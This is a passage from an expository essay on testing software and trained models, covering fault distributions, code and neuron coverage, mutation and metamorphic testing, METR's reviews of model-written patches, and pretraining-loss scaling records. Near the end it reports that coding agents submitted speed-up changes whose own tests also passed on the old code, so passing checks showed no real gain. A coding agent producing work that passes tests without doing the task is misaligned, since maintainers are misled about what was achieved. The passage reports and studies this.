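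Other researchers have not found the reversal. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues did so on five releases of a product for mobile networks:

| | Share of pre-release faults in modules with no faults afterwards |
|---|---|
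| Fenton and Ohlsson, two releases | 93%, 77% |
| Andersson and Runeson, three projects | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, five releases | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

In the 2013 data, modules with more faults before release also tended to have more afterwards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.88. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data from customers' use, so their "post-release" faults came only from tests at the installation site. However, including faults found later could only have lowered their percentages and widened the gap with the original study. Andersson and Runeson suggested that some modules are central to a system's design and remain prone to faults throughout its life.

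The reversal therefore does not hold in general. A high fault count before release can mean that a module is bad or that it was well tested, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. In all three studies, however, a small share of the modules contained most of the faults. In the five later releases, the worst 20% of modules had between 63% and 80% of the faults found before release, though they made up only about a quarter to a third of the code.

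### Predicting defects from size and complexity

Many researchers have tried to predict defects from the code itself, before anyone has used it. Fumio Akiyama made one of the first attempts in 1971, with an equation that estimated a module's defects from its length. Others tried measures of complexity. The best known is Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic number, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code and is usually one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions in it. Hewlett-Packard required programmers to redesign any module that scored above 16.

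Fenton and Neil (1999) reviewed this literature in *A critique of software defect prediction models* and judged it poor. One complaint was that many studies did not distinguish defects found in testing from those found in operation. Researchers would declare a complexity measure valid because it correlated with faults found before release, although its purpose was to predict faults that customers would encounter. If the two counts can move in opposite directions, as they did in Fenton and Ohlsson's data, a measure validated this way may lead managers to focus on the wrong modules.

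They also objected to treating size as a cause of defects. Longer modules tend to have more defects, but a regression on length leaves out the difficulty of the problem, the care taken over the design and the amount of testing. Complexity measures added little because they correlated closely with the number of lines. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) concluded that size and complexity measures predict the number of faults reasonably well but the number per line very poorly.

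A module's length may be only a weak predictor of its faults. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues examined, the correlation between a module's length and its total faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37. Even the highest figure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in faults between modules. Length is a somewhat better predictor in open-source programs. In one study of three versions of Eclipse, a programming tool, it was among the most stable predictors of faults after release.

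As an alternative, Fenton and Neil proposed Bayesian networks, which represent causes such as design effort, testing effort and use as linked probabilities. In one demonstration, they entered defect counts of fewer than 10 before release and 30 to 40 after. The network returned a high probability of very little testing and heavy use. In another, thorough testing of a complex module had found 30 to 40 defects. The network predicted that about 13 remained, of which customers would encounter about 5.

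These predictions make more sense than a simple extrapolation from the test count, but they do not show that the method works. Fenton and Neil set the network's probabilities partly from data and partly from expert judgement, so it was bound to reproduce the explanation they had built into it. Checking whether the predictions were accurate would require measurements of testing effort and use on new projects.

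### Code coverage and mutation testing

Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests runs. Statement coverage counts executable statements, and decision coverage counts the outcomes of yes-or-no decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a strict form of coverage for the most critical aircraft software.

Tests cannot find a bug in a line they never run, so coverage is useful when every test passes and developers need to know whether the program is good or the tests are weak. In *Coverage and Its Discontents*, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) count being able to measure coverage at that point as one of its great advantages.

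Tests can run every line of a program and still miss bugs. The faulty version of the next_date function, for example, treats every fourth year as a leap year. Tests for 28 February 2023 and 28 February 2024 exercise both outcomes of the line that checks whether the year is divisible by four. With a few more tests for ordinary days, month ends and invalid dates, the tests reach 100% statement and decision coverage. They all pass, but the function still gives the wrong answer for 28 February 1900. Tests that run the function without checking its output can also reach full coverage.

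Mutation testing tries to measure whether a program's tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if a test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some changes have no effect on what the program does, so no test could detect them. For example, if a loop counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference. Testers leave these equivalent mutants out of the score, though recognising them can take a lot of manual work.

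For next_date, a mutant that checks whether the year is *not* divisible by four would fail the tests for 2023 and 2024 and so be killed. The tests could kill every mutant of that line without including a year like 1900, because the tool alters rules that the programmer wrote, and the bug is a rule that the programmer left out.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage indicates how well a set of tests detects faults. They made 31,000 smaller test suites for five open-source Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' tests. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and likewise for 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests.

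They measured effectiveness in two ways. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite kills, leaving out those they treated as equivalent. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite runs, so it shows how thoroughly the tests check what they reach. For each program, Inozemtseva and Holmes calculated Kendall's τ, which compares the suites in pairs:

τ = (share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage scores better) − (share in which it scores worse)

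A τ of 1 means that coverage ranks the suites perfectly, and 0 means that it is no help. At 0.3, the suite with higher coverage is the better one in 65% of pairs, or about twice as often as it is the worse one. Ignoring suite size, the figures for statement coverage were:

| Program | Lines of code | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (office documents) | 284,000 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
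| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 724,000 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 178,000 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 126,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 80,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The raw correlations are very high partly because larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, the correlation dropped to essentially zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the kind of coverage, which is still useful. Correlations with the normalised score were generally low. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage, and Inozemtseva and Holmes questioned whether the aviation requirement was worth its cost.

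They concluded that low coverage can expose a weak test suite but high coverage does not show that a suite is good, and they advised against using coverage as a target. Their experiment has limits, some of which they point out. They treated every mutant that survived the developers' full test suite as equivalent, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants. Few of their random suites reached very high coverage, where some earlier researchers had seen a stronger effect. They also did not measure the detection of real faults. Groce and colleagues warn that mutants are spread evenly through a program, so covering more statements almost automatically gives a suite the chance to kill more of them. Real faults may be spread less evenly, so coverage might predict their detection less well.

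At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. Across about 250 Java projects, coverage correlated strongly with mutation score, and adding suite size to the model did not improve it. Six years later, members of both teams, including Holmes, helped write *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding suite size fixed was the wrong approach.

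Developers write a test when they see that no existing test runs a certain function, rather than setting out to write 100 tests. The new test increases the coverage, the number of tests and the chance of catching a fault. If coverage helps in this way, comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the benefit that the comparison was supposed to measure. Size would be a confounder if extra tests raised coverage and, independently, caught more faults. The correlations between size, coverage and faults caught are compatible with either explanation. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, because one test may check a single sum and another may run half the program.

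Chen and colleagues also describe a statistical trap. When the outcome is simply whether a suite catches a particular fault, its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. If a share p of the suites catches the fault, the maximum is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 available tests detected it. A random tenth of the tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure of test quality would have shown a correlation of only 0.56. This objection applies mainly to a 2018 study of real faults by Papadakis and colleagues, because Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutation scores, which are not yes-or-no outcomes,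 and a different kind of correlation.

For their own comparison, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. They built each test set one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage or, in a separate run, only if it killed another mutant. At each step they compared the set with a random set of the same size, and they repeated the procedure 100 times for each fault. Both methods detected more faults than random selection. Coverage did at least as well as mutation testing until the tests had covered everything they could, after which it could no longer guide the selection. The best strategy was to select tests first by coverage and then by mutants, much as Google does.

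Coverage is therefore modestly useful for helping developers choose the next test, but it is a poor reason to stop testing. Somebody had already found all 231 faults, so the experiment could not show how well either method detects the kinds of mistakes that developers tend to overlook. A coverage of 90% or a mutation score of 80% also does not translate into a number of failures per thousand uses, whereas an accuracy of 97%, despite its limits, is at least an estimate of how often the model is right.

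### Tracing, repairing and proving

The main advantage of conventional software is what engineers can do after a failure. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that a program that fails on some input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. "Input" here includes the system's state and the timing of events, which can be hard to recreate. Most trained models also repeat their mistakes on identical inputs, so they differ little from conventional software in reproducibility, except for chatbots that choose their words partly at random.

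In conventional software, a programmer can trace a reported error to its cause in the code. When the archive clerk reports that next_date gives 29 February 1900, the programmer can follow the calculation line by line to the test for divisibility by four. Adding the rule about century years corrects the result for 1900, and also for 1800 and 2100, which nobody has reported. The programmer can see from the code that the change doesn't affect 2023 or 2024.

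The programmer then adds the clerk's date to the tests as a regression test, which developers run after later changes to check that an old fault has not returned. If a colleague rewrites the function next year and forgets the century rule, the test will fail before any customer sees the error. Local repairs are riskier in large programs, where one change can break a distant part, and that risk made Adams doubt whether every fix should be sent out. Still, engineers can inspect the change and work out which parts depend on it.

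Suppose instead that a skin classifier mistakes a melanoma for a mole. Its developers can reproduce the error, but they will not find a faulty line of code, because the answer comes from millions of learned numbers that the model also uses for other predictions. Adding the photograph to the training data and retraining may correct this error without correcting similar ones, and it may make some correct answers wrong. The developers can also keep the photograph as a regression test, but passing it shows much less than passing the test for 1900, because no written rule connects that photograph with the next patient's.

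Software engineers can also prove some properties of a program. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a method in which programmers must argue mathematically that each piece of code meets its specification before anyone runs it. In three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines, the teams found more than 90% of the defects before first running the code, compared with a more usual 60%. Testing found only 53 errors in the first 20,000 lines of one of these projects, an IBM language product. In an early project that verified only part of its code, the verified code provided about half of the functions but accounted for a quarter of the errors and fewer than 10% of the severe failures.

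Two of the three authors worked at IBM, which had developed the method. The two halves of the early project may also have differed in difficulty. Mills and colleagues acknowledged that people made mistakes in the proofs, so the teams also tested the software on inputs drawn from an operational profile and reported its mean time to failure.

A correct proof covers inputs that nobody has tested. For example, a proof could show that next_date returns the right day for every valid Gregorian date. But it would only show that the function meets its specification, so if the archive also held records in the older Julian calendar, the function would get many of their dates wrong. The skin classifier has no such specification, so its developers could only try to prove something narrower, for instance that slightly brightening a certain photograph never changes the answer, which might still be wrong.

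## Software-testing methods tried on trained models

Nobody can read a trained model's rules or prove them correct, but testers have borrowed other methods from conventional software. Since 2017 they have tried coverage measures, with poor results, and tests of particular behaviours, which have exposed mistakes that accuracy scores missed. Researchers have also used ordinary software tests to score models that write code, but those scores have proved too high.

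### Neuron coverage

A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognisers and chatbots, consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number. Code coverage provides almost no information about such a model, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, in most of the systems they tested, a single random input could run 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

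They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

NC(T) = (number of neurons with output > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons)

Take a toy network with four neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Real neurons seldom have such tidy meanings, but suppose that these four respond to wheels, the colour red, noses and eyes:

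| Neuron | Output for a red car | Output for a face |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Red | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Noses | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the car alone activates two of the four neurons, so coverage is 50%. Adding the face activates the nose neuron and raises coverage to 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises coverage to 100% without any new test.

The choice of threshold matters just as much in real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured neuron coverage in eight of them. On average, the original test images covered 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

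Pei and colleagues motivated neuron coverage with a toy network that mistakes a clown for a car because the clown's nose is red. Ordinary tests would probably miss this mistake, since few photographs contain red noses. But tests with full neuron coverage can miss it too. A car activates the red neuron and a face activates the nose neuron, so a tester can cover both without showing the network a clown. Later measures count combinations of neurons, but a large network has too many combinations to test them all.

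An uncovered line of code is also more informative than an inactive neuron. A programmer can read the line, work out which input would reach it and decide what the program should then do. An inactive neuron usually provides no such information about what remains untested.

Pei and colleagues built a tool, also called DeepXplore, that searches for mistakes and raises coverage at the same time. It needs no labels, because it compares several models trained for the same job. The tool starts from an image that all of them put in the same class c, picks one model j and one inactive neuron n, and changes the image x to increase

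Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x) is the probability that model k gives to class c, the sum runs over all the models except j, and fₙ(x) is the neuron's output. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. Increasing the total pushes model j away from the shared answer, keeps the other models' answers unchanged, and activates the neuron. The computer calculates which small change to each pixel increases the total most, and repeats this step until the models disagree, which means that at least one of them is wrong.

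The tool found thousands of mistakes in 15 models, on average about one per second on a laptop. Three of the models were driving models with a mean squared error below 0.001 on their test data. In one example, a driving model correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version of the same photograph.

These results show that searching for disagreements between models finds mistakes. They are much weaker evidence for neuron coverage, which was only one part of what the tool maximised. The search misses any mistake that all the models share.

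### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link directly. They modified adversarial attacks, algorithms that alter an image slightly to make a model misclassify it, by adding a term that rewarded activating more neurons. By varying the weight on this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites, each made from 100 images. They calculated the correlation between a suite's neuron coverage and the share of its images that the model misclassified, for every combination of eight models, two attacks and four thresholds.

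Of the 64 results, only 2 were strong positive correlations, and 33 were negative. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for coverage to 35% with the largest reward. The altered images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. In one trial with handwritten digits, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, apparently because 8s activate more neurons than other digits.

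The method may account for part of the fall in success, since an algorithm that pursues two goals usually does less well on each. A successful attack is also a special kind of defect, and a model that resists attacks may still make mistakes on ordinary photographs. Other researchers have addressed both problems. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) summarises 19 empirical studies of the subject. In one of these, Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. In another, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in the suite but not with the share of images that caused errors. Surprise coverage, which compares a test's neuron outputs with those seen in training,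 was better at detecting errors and worse at detecting variety.

Newer coverage measures have their own problems. Neural Coverage, published in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the outputs of neurons vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this figure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one.

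The original proposal for the measure was to count a test only if it raises the total, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Running +10 and −10 first gives 100, because the other two tests no longer count, while running +5 and −5 first gives 62.5. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the measured coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

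Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found. In conventional software, a test that exposes a bug may run very little of the program, while a thorough suite of passing tests runs nearly all of it. This is a fair criticism of experiments that expect adversarial images to produce higher coverage than ordinary ones. But if coverage does not indicate how many faults a suite will find, supporters of coverage need to show that it has some other benefit.

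At least for language models, the benefit of coverage may be more varied test inputs. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied several coverage measures to models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new, not from the errors. Coverage tracked the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the variety of their categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests raised the number of successful attacks only slightly, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction, although it can require recording billions of neuron outputs.

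### Metamorphic testing

The two photographs of the bend illustrate another method, metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester states how a certain change in the input should affect the output, then compares two outputs with each other instead of with a label.

For a driving model f that returns a steering angle, one such relation is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 2°

where x is any photograph of a road and x′ is a slightly darker copy. If the model steers 10° to the left for the original and 8° to the right for the copy, the angles differ by 18° and the test fails. At least one of the answers must be wrong, and the tester can know this without measuring the bend.

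Passing a metamorphic test is weaker evidence, because a program can be consistent and wrong. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so adding 400 to the year given to next_date should add 400 to the year of the answer and leave the day and month unchanged. The faulty version that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes this test for every date, even though it wrongly returns 29 February for both 28 February 1900 and 28 February 2300. Similarly, a skin classifier that labels every spot a freckle passes any test that requires the same answer after the photograph is rotated.

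The change must also leave the expected answer intact. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined images made by DeepXplore and by DeepTest, which applies metamorphic relations to driving models. Many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but still had their original steering labels. A blank image doesn't show where to steer, so a model whose output differs from the label has not shown a fault. Testers therefore have to look at a sample of the altered inputs, which brings back some of the human work the method was meant to avoid.

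Metamorphic tests are another way to check coverage measures. In a 2025 study that Guo and colleagues describe, Zhou and colleagues counted how often models violated metamorphic relations. Some coverage measures correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations were not consistent across data sets, relations and test-set sizes.

### Behavioural test suites

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing models that process language. They argue that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well such models perform. A tester using CheckList fills in a grid whose rows are abilities the model should have, such as understanding negation, and whose columns are three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes.

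For a model that decides whether a hotel review is positive or negative, the tests might look like this:

| Type of test | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The room was not clean." | The model calls it negative |
| Invariance | Change "Leeds" to "York" in a review | The answer stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Add "The staff were rude." | The review does not become more positive |

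The last two types are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled reviews. The tool generates many variants of each test from a template, and the tester gets a failure rate for each ability.

A model can fail one of these tests often and still have high accuracy. If it misreads 60% of sentences with a certain kind of negation, and such sentences make up 1% of reviews, these mistakes lower its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The 60% failure rate also does not estimate how often the model will fail in use, because a tester wrote the templates instead of sampling real reviews. To estimate that, the developer must also know how common such sentences are in real reviews and whether they are as hard for the model as the templates.

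Unlike an accuracy score, the tests show developers what kind of mistake to work on. They also make it easier to speak of bugs in a model, because a failed test means the model has violated a small written requirement, such as the one about "not clean".

When Ribeiro and colleagues gave CheckList to the team behind a commercial sentiment-analysis model, the team found new bugs that it could act on, despite having already tested the model extensively. In another trial, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who did not and found almost three times as many bugs. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for neuron coverage because the bugs were mistakes that people recognised as such. It suggests that a grid of abilities helps people think of things to test. However, studies of conventional software have shown that the number of bugs found is a poor guide to how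 many remain.

### The argument for testing corner cases

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021), Rostamzadeh, Greer and two colleagues, all at Google, argue more broadly for this kind of testing. They object to the usual held-out test because it averages in several ways at once.

An overall error rate gives every example and every mistake the same weight, so it can hide poor results on rare inputs and unusually harmful errors, such as labelling a person as an animal. It also ignores the circumstances of each error, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether the junction is empty or a pedestrian is crossing.

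They argue that matching the test data to real use does not solve this problem, because even an accurate average error rate can obscure failures on rare inputs, which may be the most dangerous. They recommend that developers, like software testers, write tests for specific corner cases, rank failures by severity, test how failures affect different groups of people, and test the model together with the rest of the system.

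The argument is a convincing criticism of relying on accuracy alone, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues offer no experiment showing that their recommendations would prevent more harm. Unlike a random sample, a suite of corner cases also cannot be used to estimate how a model will perform in use. If a model passes 990 of 1,000 chosen tests, adding easy tests would raise its 99% pass rate. Developers need a random sample to learn how often the model fails and chosen cases to learn whether it fails in ways they consider intolerable.

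Thinking of the corner case to test is a harder problem. Unit tests, which check one small part of a program, depend on a developer who knows what that part should do. A trained model has no such parts to check one by one. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give Meltdown, a security flaw in computer processors, as an example of a rare but serious failure. It existed for many years before anyone reported it, even though chip makers test their products heavily.

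They suggest involving people with different perspectives, including those who know the society in which the system will operate. This should lengthen the list of cases, but nobody can tell when it is complete. Automatic searches can find some cases that nobody thought of. DeepXplore found the photograph that sent the car into the guardrail without anyone having to imagine it, although a person had to decide that changes in lighting were worth trying. Such a search will not find a harm that breaks none of the chosen rules.

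### When software tests score a model's code

When a model writes programs, its output is conventional software, so developers can run ordinary tests on it. The model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes all the tests. These tests seem a better oracle than a label because they accept any program that behaves correctly.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such scores with human judgement. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. In 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, the agent's code passed all the tests those programmers had written, which the agent could not see.

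METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes to the code) and judged whether the projects could accept them without substantial further work. None was good enough, including the four that had passed all the tests:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
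| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main function, defects were about as common in patches that had passed as in those that had not. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken. With only four patches, however, zero successes is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

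In a later, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers widely used for comparing models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones.

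That figure shows how much judgement is involved, and METR adjusted for it by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower, on average, with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

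Some of the objections were about style or the project's conventions, which matter more to the next programmer than to a user. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not solve the problem, faults the tests had missed. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one. On this benchmark, failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence against a patch than passing them was for it.

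The study probably understates what the same models could do with help. They had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models. The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the test scores from one model to the next, but this result disappeared when METR looked only at the models that had been the best of their time. About two weeks before METR published the study, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using the benchmark because of contamination.

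Acceptance by a maintainer is also an imperfect oracle. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes in which AI agents reorganised existing code. Maintainers accepted 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks for likely errors and poor style. Maintainers also reject changes for reasons unrelated to quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 fixes proposed by five coding agents and linked rejections and delays to failing tests and incomplete repairs, but also to timing and how the projects organised their work.

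A passing test can mean even less when an agent writes both the code and its tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents meant to make programs run faster. Of 30 changes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests may still confirm that the agent broke nothing, but they don't show that the program became faster. A maintainer could discover this before accepting the change by running the new tests on the old code, a check similar to mutation testing.

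## How well loss predicts what a model does

Testing a model on real tasks requires a finished model and someone to write the tests. Developers of language models can measure cross-entropy loss much earlier and with less effort. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. At any point, developers can compute the model's loss on held-out text, averaged over the tokens and expressed in nats.

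### Scaling laws

Pretraining loss is unusually predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers add computing power, data or parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that combines parameters and data:

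L = E + A / N^α + B / T^β

Here N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The estimated values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should then have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many of each takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the predicted loss only to 1.81.

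Developers can fit such a formula on small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Software engineers have never been able to make such good forecasts from the length of a program. The forecast assumes that the training method stays the same, but methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* extends the 2022 formula to account for newer models that use data and parameters more efficiently.

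### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses. OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should compare models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. The post uses the term log-perplexity, another name for the same average (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on one held-out set of text from OpenAI's codebase.

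overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token.

| | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
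| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss can evidently go with large differences in ability. But people observed the mathematical ability first and linked it to a loss value afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for the next range of loss doesn't name any particular ability either, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

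In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The scaling formula instead implies that each year's fall should be smaller than the last if a developer multiplies parameters and data by the same factor every year.

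The recent steep improvement could have a more ordinary cause than a sudden scientific advance. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once and had spare computing power to apply that research to. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, without claiming it is true. If it is right, the recent models are better at prediction, but extrapolating the steep trend into 2027 would be a mistake.

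The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. It also warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so loss per token is comparable between two models only if they split text the same way. Ord also objects that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's codebase without making them better at everything else.

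### From loss to task performance

Developers want to know what a model can do, so they need a second step that predicts task scores from loss. Researchers have looked for scaling laws for this step too. They hope that task scores, suitably transformed, will form a straight line when plotted against loss, so that they can use small models to predict how a large one will perform.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data on how well loss predicts task performance and found a close fit to a straight line in only 39% of cases. In the other 61%, performance may still have improved as loss fell, but extending a line from the small models would have misled a developer about the large one. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's set-up could also alter the trend completely.

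A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain on a task, partly because many tasks score an answer as all or nothing. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.5% of such problems. At 95% per step it solves 8%, and at 99% it solves 61%. Over that range, the loss per step falls from 0.105 to 0.010. Someone who tested only the weakest model would conclude that it couldn't solve such problems and might not expect its successors to either.

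Giving credit for each correct step would smooth out that curve. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which discusses the 39% figure, carefully chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. On some tasks, models get worse as they grow, and on others they get worse and then better.

The same paper describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that pretraining loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays fixed, even when researchers change the model's size, architecture or way of splitting text into tokens. This is compatible with the 39%, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores on a task even if the curve linking loss to scores bends unexpectedly. Loss would then be good for comparing existing models but poor for forecasting how the next one will do on a given task. The condition about data matters,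 though, because rival companies train on different data and keep it secret.

### Equal loss, different ability

Pretraining is also only the first stage. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI's post in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on the second stage.

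Kaplan's evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the public version of the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the scores from Anthropic's internal version:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
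| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

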